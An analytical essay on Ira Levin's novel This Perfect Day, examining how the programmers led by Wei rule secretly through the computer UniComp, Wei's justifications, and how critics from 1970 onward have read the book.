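# The hidden programmers behind UniComp in Ira Levin's This Perfect Day

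## The novel and the computer its people believe in

*This Perfect Day* is a 1970 science-fiction novel by the American writer Ira Levin. Its people live in a single world society and believe that a central computer, UniComp, makes every decision about their lives. Late in the book the hero learns that a small group, the programmers, rules through the computer and lives in luxury beneath it. Their leader is Wei Li Chun, whom the public believes died long ago.

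Levin (1929–2007) became known for suspense fiction, above all *Rosemary's Baby* (1967), a story of devil-worship in Manhattan that Roman Polanski filmed. *The Stepford Wives* and *The Boys from Brazil* came after *This Perfect Day*. His plots often depend on details that seem unimportant at first. Stephen King, as quoted on the book site Margins, called him "the Swiss watchmaker of suspense novels".

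The hero's official name is Li RM35M4419, but his grandfather, Papa Jan, calls him Chip, as in a chip off the old block. As a young man, Chip joins a secret circle whose members have tricked the system into weakening their drugs. The authorities catch him, and he is docile again for some years. When the drugs next wear off, he abducts Lilac, a woman from the circle. She comes to accept the escape as her own drugs wear off, and the two reach an island of runaways. Chip eventually returns to blow up UniComp. Levin tells the story from Chip's point of view, so the reader learns who governs only when Chip does.

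### The Family's daily order

The novel counts its years from the Unification, which founded the world state. Citizens call their society the Family and one another members. Men share four first names and women share another four, and a nine-character code distinguishes one Li or Anna from another. The name and code together form a "nameber", which every member wears on an unbreakable chain bracelet.

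*Big Brother, UniComp and the Circle*, a master's thesis at Leiden University (Eijmael, 2022), describes the system that relies on this bracelet. Members touch it to scanners, which are installed all over the world, to enter buildings or to obtain food, materials and services. Each touch also gives UniComp the member's location. Supervisors carry a telecomp, a portable computer that displays a member's record on the spot. Every member has such a supervisor, called an adviser. The *This Perfect Day* page on TV Tropes, a reader-written wiki, describes the adviser as part psychiatrist, part father-confessor and part parole officer.

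Each member goes to a medicenter once a month for a treatment, in a dose that UniComp calculates individually. When the secret circle asks Chip what he thinks is in it, he lists vaccines, enzymes, the contraceptive and sometimes a tranquilizer. King, who leads the circle and runs a medicenter, tells him that the treatment always contains the tranquilizer, as well as LPK, a drug that reduces aggression but also much of a person's joy and perception.

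UniComp, or Uni for short, also decides the rest of a member's life, including profession, continent, spouse and number of children, according to *This Perfect Day (Book)*, a page on Levin's official website. Members regard choosing for oneself as selfish, and selfishness as an illness. They eat "totalcakes", and rain falls only at night. They die at around 62. The Family teaches that this is the natural span and that people before the Unification had far shorter lives. Chip works out the truth on page 118 of the 2014 Corsair edition, the one Eijmael quotes. Uni has calculated that 62 is the most efficient age for members to die, and it kills them with an overdose in their ordinary treatment, varying the date by a few months to hide the pattern.

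Very little of this order depends on fear. On page 9 an adviser decides that the boy Chip, who has been asking odd questions, should have an extra treatment, and his mother is relieved. Later Chip reports a fellow member, Karl, for drawing pictures in secret. He is uneasy afterwards, but he reasons that keeping quiet would have meant abandoning a sick brother. Members inform on one another as a form of care, and the Family can point to the absence of war and hunger.

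Members learn from childhood to answer "thank Uni" when somebody thanks them for help. They say it many times a day, each time crediting the computer instead of themselves. TV Tropes compares the attitude to religion, and notes that Chip prefaces research he submits to Uni with words much like those of the confessional. Members who credit Uni for every kindness have little reason to wonder whether a person is behind its orders.

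### Machine rule and rule through a machine

The members believe they live under machine rule, in which a machine makes the decisions that matter. Chip discovers that they live under rule through a machine, in which people govern and use a machine to decide, enforce or conceal. A member at a scanner cannot tell which he lives under, because the same door stays shut in either case. The difference is who chose the computer's aims and who can change them.

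The review site Mal Warwick on Books says that UniComp makes no decisions on its own, contrary to what everyone outside believes. Wei makes a narrower claim on page 306 of the novel, where he reserves the "ultimate decisions" for untreated members, who do not receive the drugs and can therefore feel, want and decide fully. Both claims are compatible with a high degree of automation, since the computer can still do an enormous amount of routine work, such as setting the doses and job postings of a whole planet. People still rule through the machine, because they decide what its calculations are for.

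Writers on computing had discussed the same difference two decades before Levin. In December 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed *Cybernetics*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's book on control and communication in animals and machines, in *Le Monde*. The review's headline translates as "Towards the governing machine", and Triclot (2010) calls it sensational in *La machine à gouverner*. Wiener quoted the review at length and answered it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950; pages 178 to 181 of the 1954 revised edition).

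Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect information on matters such as production and markets, combine it with average human psychology, and compute how a situation would probably develop. He treated government as a game in the mathematical sense, with many players and incomplete rules. A state that owned such a machine would be the best-informed player at every level. It could beat everyone else by offering them immediate ruin or planned cooperation, without using violence from outside the game.

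He also thought the predictions would be unstable, because people react to the results of the game and its rules therefore keep changing. His example was the Gallup Poll's performance in the 1948 American election. Dubarle could think of only two conditions that would steady the predictions. In one, the mass of players is ignorant and a skilled player exploits them, perhaps by paralysing their consciousness. In the other, the players have enough goodwill to refer their decisions to one or a few people with arbitrary privileges.

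Wiener feared that a person or a group would use such machines to "increase their control over the rest of the human race". Political leaders might also govern without the machine, using techniques so narrow that a machine could have conceived them. He was not afraid that the machine would take control by itself, because he thought it was much too crude and had less than a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. For the machine itself to dominate, he added, society would have to decay until there were no statistical differences among individuals.

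Levin may never have read either man, but his Family meets both of Dubarle's conditions. The treatments and the false account of the human lifespan keep members ignorant and dull their consciousness. Members also have plenty of goodwill, but they offer it to Uni without knowing that a privileged few receive it. Wiener thought machine domination would require sameness, and in the novel the government has a programme to produce it. Chip's own job in genetic taxonomy helps to breed the remaining differences out of the population.

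The novel goes beyond Wiener's argument, because his reassurance rested partly on the weakness of the computers of his day. UniComp is immensely capable and people still rule through it, so in Levin's world a the machine's power does not determine who governs. A few pages before offering that reassurance, Wiener recalled the chess automaton of the showman Maelzel, which Edgar Allan Poe exposed as a fraud with a man hidden inside. Unlike that automaton, which could not play chess at all, UniComp does the work people credit it with, so its hidden programmers are much harder to suspect.

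### Hints before the disclosure

A new reader starts with the same belief as the members. Simon & Schuster, a publisher of the novel, describes it to buyers as set in a world ruled by a central computer and doesn't mention the programmers. But Levin planted signs of the truth from the first chapters on.

The earliest of them comes from Papa Jan, who worked on the computer's construction and wants to show his grandson Chip what UniComp really is. Chip hangs back because going would mean breaking the rules. Papa Jan asks him, on page 20, "Whose computer?" Chip hesitates and says that it is the whole Family's. Papa Jan replies that it is then partly Chip's, and that it belongs to Chip and he does not belong to it. He means to embolden the child, but his argument also exposes something odd about the official answer, because Chip partly owns a computer that he may not go and see. If the Family's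 ownership gives its members no say, an attentive reader can start to wonder who does have one.

Papa Jan then takes Chip below the memory banks that visitors see, to the real ones. Chip learns that the state shows the public a display and hides the working machine, but he still believes that the computer rules. Papa Jan also tells him about a tunnel into the site, in what seems at the time to be an old man's reminiscence. By Mal Warwick's count, Chip uses the tunnel to get in some 27 years later.

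King's remark comes during the conversation about the drugs (p. 63). When Chip protests that treatments help the members, a woman across the table answers that they help Uni, and King adds, "And the Wei-worshippers who programmed Uni". The past tense makes the remark easy to overlook, because it suggests that devotees of a dead founder wrote the program long ago and left it running. King is right that the system serves people, but he has apparently not considered that the programmers might still be at work, or that Wei might be among them.

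Chip says that people before the Unification gave up efficiency for freedom and that "we've done the reverse". Lilac objects on page 125 that the members didn't do it, and that it "was done for us". She comes close to asking who did it, but neither she nor Chip raises the question.

The boldest clue is what the book labels a child's rhyme for bouncing a ball. It has four couplets, each beginning with the names of the Family's four heroes, Christ, Marx, Wood and Wei, in a different order. Bob Wood and Wei are Levin's inventions, the two men behind the Unification. The second couplet ends "All but Wei were sacrificed". A member can take this to mean that the other three died for the cause and Wei died naturally. Read literally, the line excludes Wei from the dead, and TV Tropes says that the rhyme "secretly gives away" the revelation. The other couplets thank the four men for the perfect day,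 for schools and parks, and for making people humble and good, but the rhyme never mentions the computer that members thank all day.

The rhyme doesn't explain how Wei could have lived so long in a world where people die at 62. Levin supplies the answer in passing, when Chip and Lilac read a pre-Unification novel in which an elderly character has a transplant to prolong his life. According to TV Tropes, the scene seems to relate to the recent death of an older member of their circle, and its connection to Wei becomes clear only in retrospect.

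Chip notices none of this, even after years on the island. On page 249, while planning his attack, he tells Julia, who will fund it, that he would like to find out whether they could reprogram Uni instead of destroying it. He says it would not be so bad if the Family were running the computer "instead of vice versa". He hates Uni by now, but he still believes it rules the Family.

Shortly before Chip leaves the island, he and Lilac consider whether Uni might have spies among the islanders (p. 264). Chip decides that it cannot, because anyone secretly on Uni's side would need treatments to stay that way, and nobody on the island receives them. His reasoning assumes that no one with a clear head would choose to serve Uni, but the programmers do so untreated.

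## How Wei and the programmers run the Family

Dover, one of the people Chip takes with him to destroy UniComp, is untreated and secretly serves it. Chip first met him on the way to the island of Majorca, which its government calls Liberty. A man at sea had pretended to welcome Chip and Lilac, then stolen their boat at gunpoint and left them in the water. Dover picked them up. He worked for Immigrants' Assistance, which gave him a good reason to meet newcomers and get to know them. He later provides the crossing back to Uni's territory as well. Eijmael reads his name as an allegory because he provides the crossing between Uni's territory and the island.

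### Dover's gun

Chip plans to blow up the computer's refrigeration plant. The novelist Jo Walton, in a review for the site Reactor, describes UniComp as a supercooled mainframe with no backups, so the loss of its cooling would wipe its memory. Ashi, another runaway, warns Chip that people have had the same idea and tried it "a dozen times" (p. 240). None of them came back, according to Mises Daily's *Ira Levin and This Perfect Day*, the transcript of a 2010 podcast. Chip still raises money and, after months of searching, finds five people to go with him.

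Only some of them reach UniComp. Mal Warwick on Books gives Chip two companions at the end and Mises Daily gives him one, but the counts agree if Mises Daily leaves out Dover. They enter through the tunnel that Papa Jan once told Chip about. As they reach the computer, Dover turns a gun on the others and marches them down to a luxurious underground city, where Wei welcomes them. He and the programmers have arranged for the most daring and resourceful incurables to get this far, and he wants the newcomers to stay and become programmers.

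Chip had reasoned that a spy would need treatments to stay on Uni's side, and that nobody on the island received any. He was right about the island, but wrong to think that only drugs could make a person loyal to Uni. He had some reason to think so, since his own resentment of Uni had grown into hatred as his drugs wore off (p. 166), and Lilac had come round to escaping once hers did. But the untreated people he knew on the island were mostly runaways and natives who had never belonged to the Family. As far as he could tell, he had never met anyone who could think clearly and still wanted Uni to govern.

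The programmers could hardly have used a spy who was still on the drugs, because the job requires Dover to lie to his friends for as long as he knows them and then threaten to shoot them.

### How rebels become programmers

Some members resist the drugs naturally, and others learn to trick the system into giving them less. The programmers do not let these people escape easily. Mises Daily says that Uni helps malcontents to escape, but only if they first overcome certain obstacles on their own. When the authorities broke up the secret circle, King killed himself before they could catch him. Chip had to wait years for another chance, which came when an earthquake delayed his treatment.

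The help is easy to mistake for luck or a trap. While Chip and Lilac wait on the coast, a haze settles over the sea, and Chip wonders whether Uni has created it to stop them just short of freedom (p. 210). When an empty boat then turns up on the beach, he calls it "too convenient" and suspects a trick (p. 211). He is right that somebody put it there for them, but it is meant to get him out of the Family, not to keep him in it as he fears.

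The islands that runaways escape to serve as prisons. Majorca is one of many that the Family has removed from its maps, and Mal Warwick lists Madagascar, Cuba and the Andamans among the others. Runaways on an island can no longer unsettle the treated population, and the Family needs no guards there because local conditions mostly keep them under control. TV Tropes describes Majorca as a military dictatorship that keeps its immigrants poor and without rights. The natives call them "steelies", after their old bracelets. The Falklands, renamed Americanueva, are lawless.

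Immigrants on Majorca can choose their work, marry whom they like and have children, but they live in poverty. According to Mises Daily, the island's government makes that poverty permanent for anyone without political connections. Chip begins to suspect that Uni has sent him there on purpose. When he tells a gathering of natives and refugees that they must fight instead of adjusting to a prison, one of them advises him to be grateful for his wife, his coming child and a little freedom. Most people on the island follow that advice. The programmers are interested in the few who can't, and the misery on the island helps the programmers find them, since hardly anyone who was comfortable in exile would have a reason to go back and attack Uni.

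The programmers send agents, whom TV Tropes calls "shepherds", to join the groups planning these attacks. Dover, one of these agents, describes the islands to Chip as devious prisons. This is true, and it is also a good way to encourage an angry man to attack the people who run them. A shepherd inside the group can spoil any plan that really endangers the computer and bring the survivors to Wei alive.

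Wei then makes his offer. The newcomers aren't really free to refuse, because they arrived at gunpoint and have learned a secret that would bring down the government if they took it home. But the offer is generous, and it seems to persuade some of them. A man named Karl tells Chip underground that any system the Family set up for itself would be much less efficient than Uni (p. 310).

Walton sees the whole arrangement as a way of selecting programmers. Uni needs them, but treated people don't make good ones, so the entry requirement is to escape and then attack Uni. The drugs that make members easy to govern also remove the initiative a programmer needs, so Wei can't promote his most obedient subjects. A runaway who reaches the computer has already got past the scanners, survived on the island, raised money and led other people into danger. No examination inside the Family could test for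 all of that.

The same procedure protects the government from its ablest enemies. Each attack that gets through permanently removes a natural leader from the islands. The remaining islanders know only that nobody returns, and they use this as an argument against trying again. Executing the attackers would discourage the islanders just as well, but Wei would lose the recruits.

The obvious weakness of the arrangement is that it tests courage and ability much better than loyalty. Every successful group brings explosives and a hatred of Uni to the place where they could do the most harm. Wei relies on his shepherd until the last moment, and then on comfort and persuasion to change the newcomers' minds. He can't drug them, because a recruit on treatments would be no use to him.

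Walton's one complaint about the design is that Wei means to abolish it. If the islands are necessary, she argues, they ought to remain necessary. Wei tells Chip on page 309 that he looks forward to a Family so improved by breeding that it no longer needs treatments, and to "a corps of ever-living programmers so that the islands too can be unified". The words "so that" partly answer her objection, because they link unifying the islands to the programmers' immortality. Wei needs the islands as long as programmers die and he has to replace them. If they lived for ever, he could do without recruits, and if members were docile from birth, there would be no more runaways to send there. He would still lose the supply of new talent, but he seems not to mind.

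### Ranks above and below ground

The programmers' city lies under a Family stronghold on Lake Geneva, now the Lake of Universal Brotherhood. The programmers wear silk and fine wool, eat gourmet food and live as long as they can. Wei cuts up a steak while he talks to Chip about the future perfection of humanity. The rest of the Family, about eight billion people according to Mal Warwick, wear cheap synthetic clothes, eat totalcakes and die at around 62.

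Young attendants wait on the programmers day and night. The attendants know that Wei is alive, which almost nobody above ground does, but they have no part in governing. The programmers' power therefore does not come from knowing the secret.

Most of the programmers grew up in the Family and ran away from it, as Chip did. Despite their title, they aren't allowed to program Uni. Wei keeps that privilege for himself, and the others do administrative work, including dealing with members who resist the drugs.

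Wei has stayed alive by having his head transplanted onto one young body after another. When Chip meets him, he has the body of an athlete. Mal Warwick dates the end of the story to the year 172 of the Unification, so Wei, who was already an adult when he helped found the world state, must be about two hundred years old. The operation works because the Family's breeding programme has made people so alike that nobody's body rejects a transplant. Members sing that they are "a single perfect breed". As a genetic taxonomist, Chip unknowingly helped keep Wei supplied with compatible bodies.

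Some readers describe this government as an oligarchy, or rule by a small group. Ralph Raico's review *Levin, "This Perfect Day"* (1975) refers to a world state run by a "self-appointed elite", and Mises Daily describes the programmers as the people who make the rules for everyone else. There is a good case for this view, because one man could not administer a whole planet, and the programmers' shared secret, comforts and long lives give them an incentive to keep the system going.

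But "self-appointed" suits Wei much better than the others. They came to him as captives, through a test he had helped to set, and they owe him their positions. They are a privileged civil service with no authority to change what Uni does, and Wei alone controls the Family's basic rules. A programmer who thought that members should live to 70 would have to persuade Wei, who could make the change himself.

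### Who decides that members die at 62

Chip works out the truth about the age of death while he still believes that Uni governs. He tells Lilac and King that Uni found 62 "better than bothering with artificial hearts" (p. 118). By that age a member's replacement has finished training and is waiting to start. Mises Daily explains the choice of age by saying that members, on average, begin to cost the Family more than they benefit it shortly after their 62nd birthday.

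The calculation is simple to write down. Let b(a) be what an average member of age a contributes to the Family in a year, and c(a) what that member uses up. A computer with records on everybody can estimate both and look for the age at which c(a) overtakes b(a). Different medical care would change both curves, so the computer can also compare the results with and without artificial hearts.

Uni can't work out from any amount of data that b(a) should include a member's work but not the member's wish to go on living, or that people should die once they consume more than they contribute. Those are choices about what the Family is for. If Uni were instructed to give each member as many good years as possible, it would use the same records to arrive at a different age of death, and it would probably provide many artificial hearts.

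Chip is nearly right when he says that Uni is "programmed for efficiency", but like King he assumes the programming was finished long ago. In the same discussion, one character calls control over people's lifespans the ultimate realization of what Wei and Wood believed. This is closer to the truth than anyone there realizes, because they all believe Wei is dead.

The rule looks different once Chip has met Wei, but Uni still does the arithmetic and carries out the killing. If the population stays at eight billion and nearly everyone dies at about 62, Uni has to kill roughly 129 million members a year, or some 350,000 a day. It also has to set about 3,000 monthly treatments every second. The programmers can't look at these cases one by one, so Uni decides, in the ordinary sense of the word, which day a particular member dies.

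People decided that efficiency should come first, and some of them benefit from exceptions to that rule. Uni doesn't give members artificial hearts because they are too much trouble, while Wei receives one entire body after another. Uni may have calculated this exemption too, on the grounds that an experienced ruler is worth more to the Family than a worker whose replacement is ready. Wei would still be responsible for it, since he alone can tell Uni how to measure a person's worth, and he rates very highly by that measure.

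Members can't change the rule because they don't know it exists. An adviser can order an extra treatment for an odd child but has no say in how long the child will live. The programmers know the truth and could argue with Wei about it. Only Wei could have the rule rewritten without asking anybody.

Uni does not choose its own aims, and TV Tropes notes that it never turns against its makers and does exactly what they designed it to do. But it must make some decisions itself, because people could not set 3,000 doses a second. So neither the statement on Levin's official website that the supercomputer dictates everything nor Mal Warwick's claim that it decides nothing on its own can be literally true.

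Wei's phrase about "ultimate decisions" fits the scale of the work better. It implies that Uni can make lesser decisions, but doesn't define which ones those are. Wei must be the one who decides the purpose of the whole system, and Uni the one that sets the dose for each member, but either could have chosen 62 as the age at which members die. Wei may have picked the number himself, approved it when Uni produced it, or told Uni to be efficient and never asked what followed. In all three cases, he had the power to change the age but left it at 62.

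## Wei's case for secret rule and how the novel answers it

Wei makes his case over a meal, after Chip asks why the Family can't make its own decisions (p. 306). His answer and the remarks around it, which Eijmael quotes, amount to an argument with four premises:

- Only untreated people can make the ultimate decisions about the Family.
- Untreated people can't live as ordinary members do, and shouldn't have to.
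- The Family could not govern itself reasonably even without the drugs, because undrugged people are mean, foolish and aggressive, and act mostly from selfishness and fear. The islands show this.
- The goal is perfection, meaning a Family so improved by breeding that it needs no treatments, and programmers who never die.

Wei concludes that a small untreated group should govern everybody else and live better than they do.

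### Whether the Family could govern itself

Members on treatments are unfit to govern. But Wei's government gives them the drugs that make them unfit, so he can't use their unfitness to justify ruling them.

Wei seems to anticipate this objection. When Chip asks about the Family as it is, Wei replies that it would be no better untreated. If he is right, stopping the drugs would only turn docile people who can't decide into aggressive people who decide badly. His evidence is the island where Chip has been living, which he calls a "sample" of untreated humanity.

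Majorca partly supports Wei's case. The first man Chip and Lilac met on the way there robbed them and left them in the sea. Natives who have never had a treatment keep the immigrants poor and without rights, so the Family's drugs can't be the cause.

The island is still a poor sample of free people. The programmers took it off the maps, filled it with people who had never handled money or chosen a job, and kept removing those with the most initiative. In a podcast that Mises Daily transcribed, Jeff Riggenbach blames the island's poverty on its government's meddling in the economy. On his account, a better government could make the same people richer. The island also has people like Julia, a general's sister according to TV Tropes, who pays for an attack meant to free billions of strangers. Her action is hard to explain by selfishness or fear.

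Wei has another difficulty, because the programmers are untreated too, and many came from the islands. If untreated people are too selfish and frightened to govern, he needs a reason to trust the programmers. The test they passed is not enough, since a selfish person can be daring and resourceful enough to pass it, and Wei himself never took it.

### Perfection, comfort and secrecy

Ralph Raico returned to the novel in *This Perfect Hell*, a 1998 Mises Wire article. He describes scientists who are breeding out aggressiveness and egotism and replacing them with docility and loving kindness. The monthly treatments are a stopgap until the scientists succeed.

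If they did succeed, Wei would lose his reason for keeping the Family out of government. Members would be untreated but would no longer have the faults that he thinks make untreated people unfit to rule. Yet he plans for programmers who live for ever, which makes sense only if he expects the improved members to be obedient by nature and still unable to govern. Their dependence would then be much harder to undo than it is now. Chip recovered his judgement when an earthquake delayed his dose, but missing a dose would not help people who were born docile.

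Perfection also lets Wei avoid the question of consent. When the secret circle first told Chip that his body was his own and not Uni's, he found the idea absurd, because he thought consent had nothing to do with a treatment that kept him and the whole Family healthy. Raico explains that the Family recognises no ethical or political conflicts, only medical problems. Wei treats Chip's green eye the same way. When Chip says he doesn't need it changed to match the brown one, Wei is shocked, because the Family must never accept "an imperfection that can be remedied" (p. 309). If wanting to keep one's own eye is a defect, then so is wanting a different government, and nobody can have a good reason to object to Wei's.

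The programmers' comforts need a separate defence. Wei says that untreated people can't spend their lives on cakes, television and *Marx Writing*, one of the handful of pictures on the Family's walls. He is probably right that they would be miserable. Riggenbach, with some irony, presents the comforts as a small price for the value that such talented people give the Family. Steak and silk for a few people do cost very little in a world of eight billion. But better food and something to read would be enough to make an untreated life bearable, without attendants day and night or new bodies for Wei. The luxury also exempts the people who administer the Family's rules from following them, including the rule that members die at 62.

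None of the four premises gives a reason for secrecy. If members are as docile as his system makes them, Wei could presumably tell them that untreated people make the final decisions, and most would thank those people as readily as they thank Uni. He might answer that the news would unsettle the few whose drugs work badly. But secrecy also prevents everyone outside the city from checking whether his decisions are good, and he offers nothing to make up for that.

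### Peace, plenty and Karl's point

Wei can point to an impressive record. The Family has no war or hunger, and TV Tropes also credits it with eradicating disease, saving the environment and terraforming three planets. Its members' contentment is also real. Walton notes that they have none of the backbiting or fear found among the people of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. She thinks Levin deliberately sets this contentment against the possibility of joy and pain, and that he firmly favors joy and pain. A reader, especially one who has been hungry, could choose contentment instead.

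Riggenbach doubts that the Family could have produced this record. He asks how a command economy, in which the state decides what everyone makes and receives, could deliver even the Family's modest prosperity or last for more than a century. In a market, he argues, a builder choosing between steel and plastic for a water main can compare their prices, which reflect how badly other people want each material. A state that owns everything has no such prices of its own. It can copy those of freer economies abroad, but the Family has no outside economy large enough to copy. Riggenbach concludes that even the badly run island ought to be richer than the Family.

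Levin makes the planner's job easier than in real life. Uni records what members take, and their needs hardly vary. Everyone eats the same cake, which comes in a second flavour only halfway through Chip's life, and the drugs discourage people from wanting anything else. A computer with such complete records might work out for itself how scarce each material is. Riggenbach may still be right about real economies, in which case the prosperity that is Wei's best evidence exists only because Levin wrote it. In the story, though, the prosperity is real, so Chip can't answer Wei by denying it.

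Karl, who talks to Chip underground, draws on the same record when he says any system the Family set up for itself would be a lot less efficient than Uni (p. 310). He is probably right, but the members never chose the goals Uni serves. A less efficient system that let them live past 62 might suit them much better.

Even after Chip began to doubt the Family, he still judged people by their output, as it had taught him to. When he was in the secret circle and on weaker drugs, he read old history books from a museum storeroom and was amazed by how many "non-productive members" the old world had supported, among them soldiers, lawmakers, bankers and share-traders. Riggenbach objects that bankers and share-traders are productive.

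Karl also leaves out the possibility that members could keep the computer and give it different instructions. He compares Uni only with whatever the Family might build from nothing.

### Nine months of pretending

Chip doesn't win the argument underground. After a few cautious attempts to confide in people, he gives up and works to gain Wei's trust, partly by letting the doctors replace his green eye with a brown one. The eye matters a great deal to him. According to Walton, he shares it with his grandfather's grandfather, who went on the first Mars expedition, and it is the reason for his nickname.

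Chip's sacrifice is clever because Wei has told him that accepting a flaw is wrong, so Wei can easily take the operation as a sign that Chip now agrees with him. Dover won Chip's trust on the island by pretending to share his aims, and Chip now uses the same method to win Wei's trust.

Nine months later another group of incurables arrives. Chip leaves their welcome party to use their explosives on the computer. Wei fights him, and Chip shoots Wei. *This Perfect Day By Ira Levin (2017)*, a blog review, quotes what Wei says just before he dies: "there's joy in having it, in controlling, in being the only one." Chip then blows up UniComp. On his way to the surface he repeats the remark about joy to an angry programmer and adds, "Everything else was rationalization. And self-deception."

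To explain Chip's success, Eijmael cites the critic Alan Sinfield, who argued that dissent comes from conflicts within a social order more than from special qualities in the dissenter. This fits the explosion well, because Wei's own way of recruiting programmers puts both Chip and the next group's bomb within reach of the computer. Eijmael also concludes that nobody could remove every human trait from a whole population. That is true of the Family, but it doesn't explain how Chip got to the computer, since earlier rebels had also kept their human traits and still failed.

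### What Wei's last words prove

Chip treats Wei's admission as decisive, but a bad motive doesn't make an argument false. A surgeon who operates mainly for the fee may still be right that the patient needs the operation. Likewise, Wei could enjoy power and still be right that an untreated Family would go back to war. Calling his argument a "rationalization", as Chip does, explains why Wei found it attractive but doesn't settle whether its premises are true.

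The admission damages Wei's claim to be the right person to rule. He said that untreated people are unfit to govern because they usually act from selfishness. By his own account, he rules for the pleasure of it, so his objection applies to him as well.

Wei's enjoyment of "being the only one" also explains the parts of his government that his argument couldn't justify. He keeps the power to program Uni to himself and tries never to die. A ruler who wanted only a peaceful, well-fed Family would not need to be the sole person who can program Uni, and would have good reason to train a successor.

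Chip is about to kill Wei when Wei says this, so Wei may partly be trying to tempt him with the same pleasure. Even then, after nine months of talking to Chip about perfection, Wei would be showing what he thinks the job offers.

Chip's other word, "self-deception", is kinder to Wei but in some ways more worrying, because it implies that Wei at least partly believed he was serving the Family. If a ruler has to answer to others, they may tell him that he is confusing his own pleasure with the public good. Wei had made sure that nobody could overrule him, and the members, who had the most reason to complain, didn't know he was alive. His motives would have mattered much less if anyone else had been able to change Uni's instructions.

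### Reprogramming or destroying Uni

Before the attack, Chip told Julia that he hoped to reprogram Uni for the Family instead of destroying it. When she called it "a monster straight out of hell", he agreed, but added "At least the way it is now" (p. 249). Eijmael writes that only demolishing the computer could end its control. But Wei could have ended that control at any time by giving Uni new instructions, so the problem was who could give them.

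Chip never gets that ability, because Wei doesn't let even the programmers he trusts program Uni. Once Wei is dead, nobody he allowed to do it is left. Waiting for a better opportunity would also have been terrible for the members, because Uni puts nearly 100 million of them to death during the nine months Chip spends underground.

Even if Chip had managed to reprogram UniComp, he would have faced a political problem. The Family can't run anything while it is on drugs, so someone untreated would have to decide how quickly to reduce the doses and what to tell people. For months or years, Chip and a few helpers would make the ultimate decisions for a population that couldn't yet make them. That is Wei's first premise, and Chip would be in Wei's position, with the same pleasure available to him. Blowing up the computer prevents anyone, including Chip, from taking over from Wei.

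Blowing up Uni is also a very blunt way to free people who depend on it for food. Without Uni the scanners can't open doors or release meals, and the vaccines stop along with the tranquilizer. If the disruption killed one member in a hundred, 80 million people would die, about as many as Uni kills in seven and a half months. That comparison might favour the explosion if the disruption was short and no deadlier than that. But Chip can't know how bad it will be, and the people who bear the risk have had no say in it.

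Levin ends the book before any of this becomes clear. Chip is in a helicopter on his way to Majorca, where he hopes to find Lilac and their son, when he sees rain in the daytime for the first time in his life. The rain is a welcome sign that Uni has stopped, but it also means that the weather control has failed, and the Family relied on similar technology to prevent earthquakes. The settlements on other planets have their own central computers, and the ending leaves their future open.

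A reader's review on the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap says that each reader must decide whether the ending is happy. The answer depends largely on whether Wei was right about untreated people. Treatments are monthly, so within about a month of the explosion almost everyone on Earth will have missed one. Billions of people will start to feel anger and desire at full strength, probably while food is short, and with no practice at governing themselves. Their behavior would test Wei's claim far better than the islands do, but the test would hardly be fair, since his government raised them never to choose anything.

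## How readers have understood the programmers, from 1970 to 2026

Readers mostly agree that Chip wins, but they disagree about whom or what he beats. Some say a computer rules the novel's world, others say people do, and a few say both in the same review.

### Early reviews and a prize

One of the first reviews, in the American book-trade magazine Kirkus Reviews (1969), was hostile. The magazine's website dates both the review and the novel to February 1969, but Random House published the book in 1970, so the year is probably a mistake. The reviewer found the novel as lifeless as the world it describes and called it "Uni-vacuous". The reviewer attributes "omniscient surveillance" to UniComp and doesn't say who governs, but mentions a confrontation with Wei, quotes the couplet that excludes him from the dead, and adds that Chip learns for what higher purposes "he has been chosen". Readers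 could guess from these remarks that Wei is alive and that somebody picked Chip.

Ralph Raico was far more enthusiastic in his 1975 review, *Levin, "This Perfect Day"*, and clearer about who rules. He reported that the novel had spread by word of mouth among libertarians, who want to minimize the state's power over individuals. Besides the "self-appointed elite", he wrote of a society regimented through the "misuse of computers", which implies that somebody is misusing them. He also named Wei as a villain and likened him to Chou En-lai, then the premier of China, but did not reveal where Wei lives or how Chip meets him.

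Two critics writing in reference books were less enthusiastic. The novelist Cherry Wilder, in *Twentieth-Century Science-Fiction Writers* (1986), praised the writing and invention but thought the ideology of Levin's utopia "weak". David Pringle gave the novel two stars out of four in *The Ultimate Guide to Science Fiction* (1990). He considered it a slick and professional update of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, "lacking in originality".

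Wilder's complaint matters less if Wei's last words are true, because the ideology then served mainly to cover his pleasure in control. Pringle is right about the drugs and the contentment, which Huxley had already described. But Huxley's World Controllers govern in public, and one of them talks to a group of students early in *Brave New World*. Levin's rulers let people believe that a computer governs, so his account of who rules differs greatly from Huxley's.

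In 1992 the Libertarian Futurist Society, which honours fiction that favours individual freedom, gave the novel its Prometheus Hall of Fame award. The award is consistent with seeing either the machine or Wei as the ruler, since a libertarian could object equally to both.

### Levin's phrase and later readers

In 2002, Levin himself seemed to attribute control of the novel's society to the computer rather than its programmers. Asked why his books so often became cultural reference points, he said that suspense situations interested him only if they affected society at large, and gave several of his novels as examples, including "the computer-controlled society of This Perfect Day". His answer appears in *The Levin Seven*, a page on his official website.

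In this phrase, Levin described how the society is controlled but not who controls it. Computers run the traffic lights in many cities, for example, but a council still decides which roads get priority. Levin may have been protecting the surprise, although in the same answer he gave away the cloning in *The Boys from Brazil*, which readers of that book also have to wait to discover. He was naming each novel's subject in a few words, so the remark is poor evidence of who he thought ruled the Family.

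Jeff Riggenbach said on his podcast in 2010 that the Family hires its would-be saboteurs to make its rules. But in the Mises Daily transcript he also says that "Uni has decided" when members should die, and that the programmers help Uni make the best decisions. In his account, people and the machine govern together. He names Wei only as one of the four thinkers behind the society and never says that Wei is alive, so the programmers he describes appear to have no chief.

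The Libertarian Futurist Society published an appreciation of the novel in a 2020 series on its older prizewinners. Grossberg, in *The rise of the Therapeutic State*, describes people "ruled by a central AI computer called UniComp" and leaves out the programmers. He compares the Family's condition to life under Lenin, Stalin, Hitler and Mao, but doesn't mention that the novel has a human dictator too.

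Two years later Eijmael was much more explicit. She writes that citizens consider UniComp independent, but that it is "actually controlled by Wei" and the programmers. She calls the system technocratic. A technocracy is government by technical experts, and her thesis mentions an American movement that wanted engineers to run the country. The label suits the Family's devotion to efficiency but fits the programmers badly, because Wei chooses them for daring and resourcefulness and then forbids them to program.

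She also gives the opposite description in her thesis, writing that members lost their freedom "because the computer decided everything for them", and she reads the novel as being about what would happen if no one controlled technological developments. In the story, Wei controls them very closely. She comes closer to describing Wei's position when she quotes the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that political power asserts itself through power over "the machine process".

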